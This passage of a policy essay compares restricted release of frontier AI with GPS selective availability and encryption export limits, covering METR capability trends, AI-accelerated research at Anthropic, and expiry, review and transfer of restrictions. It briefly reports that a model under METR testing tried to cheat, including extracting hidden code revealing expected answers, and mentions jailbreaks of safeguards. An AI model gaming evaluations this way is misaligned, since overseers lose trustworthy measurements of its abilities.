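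If every new model reaches the public after the same delay, the public stays behind by a constant ratio. With a four-month delay, public models can always do tasks half as long as the best models can. But the gap in hours widens. Public models might at first do one-hour tasks while the best models do two-hour tasks, and a year later the figures might be eight and sixteen hours.

The figures behind this calculation are uncertain. METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The strongest models had reached about that length by May. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat,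 which included extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

In November, METR published results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that models kept improving fast on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

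The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that METR's trend badly overstates what AI does in real workplaces. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that models handle much shorter tasks than the tests imply. From June to October, the length of real task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's trend predicts. Both measures can be right, because messy office work differs from a test with a clear answer. For ordinary work, the loss from a delay is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. For hacking, the loss may be about as large as the table suggests, because an attacker can check at once whether an exploit works.

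Fast progress also makes it harder to open a technology in steps. When officials raised the limit on encryption exports from 40 bits to 56, the new limit meant much the same a year later. If officials let the public use AI that could do tasks of up to eight hours, then on the faster trend the best models would be twice as far ahead of that limit after four months. Officials would have to raise the limit eightfold every year to stop the public falling further behind. A gradual opening of AI would therefore need a limit tied to something that moves, such as the best model or the best open-weight one.

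### Whether innovation outruns control

Porteous and Kaplan infer from GPS that innovation will outrun attempts to control AI too. But they think temporary restrictions can still be useful, as the deliberate GPS error was in giving the government time to develop jamming and a better military signal. They apply the same reasoning to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow the automated development of AI. They argue that worldwide limits might be useful for a while, but that targeted denial, such as checking customers and refusing to serve known bad actors, would probably last longer.

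The GPS record supports only part of this inference, because civilian workarounds alone did not persuade the Defense Department to end the error. GPS and AI also differ in who makes the advances. Civilian engineers improved their receivers and corrections while the GPS signal stayed the same, so each advance weakened the restriction. With AI, the companies that restrict the strongest models also make most of the advances, and their next model makes the old restriction pointless and gives them something new to restrict. Only progress by developers outside their control weakens a restriction as differential correction did, and open-weight developers are still a few months behind.

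Porteous and Kaplan compare the GPS error with Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to a weaker model and leave the stronger one's ability intact. The comparison is loose because differential correction subtracted an error from a true signal, and no similar correction can turn an answer from the older model, Opus 4.8, into Fable's answer. Jailbreaks are a closer match for differential correction, but the developer can respond to them, as Anthropic did when it trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique in less than three weeks. AI safeguards might therefore lose effectiveness more slowly than the GPS error did, at least while the developer hosts the model.

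Porteous and Kaplan concede that the analogy is imperfect because AI has no single programme office or chokepoint, more than a dozen developers are not far behind the leaders, and models improve almost every month. The number of developers supports their conclusion, but the pace of improvement partly undermines it, because the public could stay behind the leaders even as each restriction wears out.

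### A lead that builds on itself

Some people expect early holders of advanced AI to pull further ahead, the opposite of what happened with GPS. An AI model can write code and run experiments for the next model, whereas sharp satellite images do not help anyone build a better satellite. Whoever has the best model first may therefore develop the next one sooner.

The main evidence on how fast AI is changing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI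 for research. METR relied partly on test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

This could widen a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and then moves twice as fast as its rivals for a year. It makes 24 months of ordinary progress while they make 12, so its lead grows to 16 months. At 1.3 times their speed, the lead would grow to about 7.6 months, and at three times their speed, to 28. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, who also use AI in their research. If they speed up as much, the lead does not grow. Opening strong models to the public helps rivals speed up, so withholding a model could widen the lead in a way that withholding GPS accuracy could not.

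Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much. The November finding that models are weaker at judgement suggests that people still have to choose what to research. There is decent evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but outsiders can examine little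 evidence about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

Outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In the 1990s anyone with a receiver and a surveyed point could measure how much worse the public GPS signal was, but the public can't measure how far it is from a model it has never seen. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration becomes visible only when one counts the companies' unreleased models. Estimates of how far the public lags rely on released models, so they may be too low.

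Early holders might also shape the rules before anyone else has access. NDTV Profit reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic support regulations that could entrench the leading companies and disadvantage smaller ones. Leicht expects that once Washington controls access, it would eventually use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it already does with trade and intelligence. These are predictions, though they have some basis in how the parties behave now. Software firms in the 1990s could tell Congress exactly which sales they were losing, but people without access to an unreleased model have a harder time showing what they are missing.

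### Expiry, review and transfer applied to AI

The earlier restrictions included provisions that made them easier to end. The simplest is in the 2020 satellite imagery rules, which let extra conditions on a satellite lapse unless officials justify keeping them. A government order restricting an AI model could likewise expire after, say, six months, roughly the time open-weight models have taken to catch up.

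Officials would have to decide what starts the clock. If each new version restarted it, the restrictions on a company that released a model every two months would never expire. Officials could instead start it when a model reaches a level of ability, such as writing working exploits for a given share of known flaws, but they would then need tests that models can't cheat on and that still work as models improve. They would also need different terms for biology, where a head start of a few months helps defenders much less. An expiry rule for government orders would not cover limits that companies set for themselves. A company would have to bind itself through contracts or a published policy, and it could later rewrite the policy.

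In its 1996 GPS policy, the US government promised a review every year from 2000, which would be too slow for AI. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 55% during the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. Reviews could instead follow events, such as the release of a successor or of an equivalent open-weight model. Reviewers would need standing access to the developer's evidence. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones points out that such access is at the company's discretion. Reviewers would also need to be able to tell the public what they had left out. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but the government has not published even the framework for its own reviews.

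The same GPS policy told the Defense Department to develop a replacement while the error stayed on. Porteous and Kaplan call such an arrangement a "succession path" and say that AI safeguards lack one. They list possible replacements, including better tests, ways to verify how people use computing power, and ways to trace misuse to its source. They write that work on these proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project". To copy the GPS policy, a government would have to pay for that work when it imposed a restriction and make a named agency responsible for finishing it.

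Transferring control would be harder. The government moved encryption licences from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the National Science Foundation left its network to private companies. Private companies already control the strongest AI, so a transfer would mean giving some of their power to an outside body that could both approve and delay releases. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluated GPT-5.6 before its release. The center would probably need a new law, because the June executive order does not authorise compulsory licences. Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and it still has not.

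Other countries would need guarantees of their own. The Chicago Policy Review article argues that Washington should tell allies what determines the level of AI they get, when it can restrict their access, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on. Leicht prefers a deal that does not depend on Washington's promises. A country would offer cheap energy to an American company's data centre in exchange for a contract guaranteeing access to the best models. If the company broke the contract, its expensive data centre would lose power. This protects the country only if the company fears that loss more than its own government, and Anthropic's quick compliance in June makes that doubtful.
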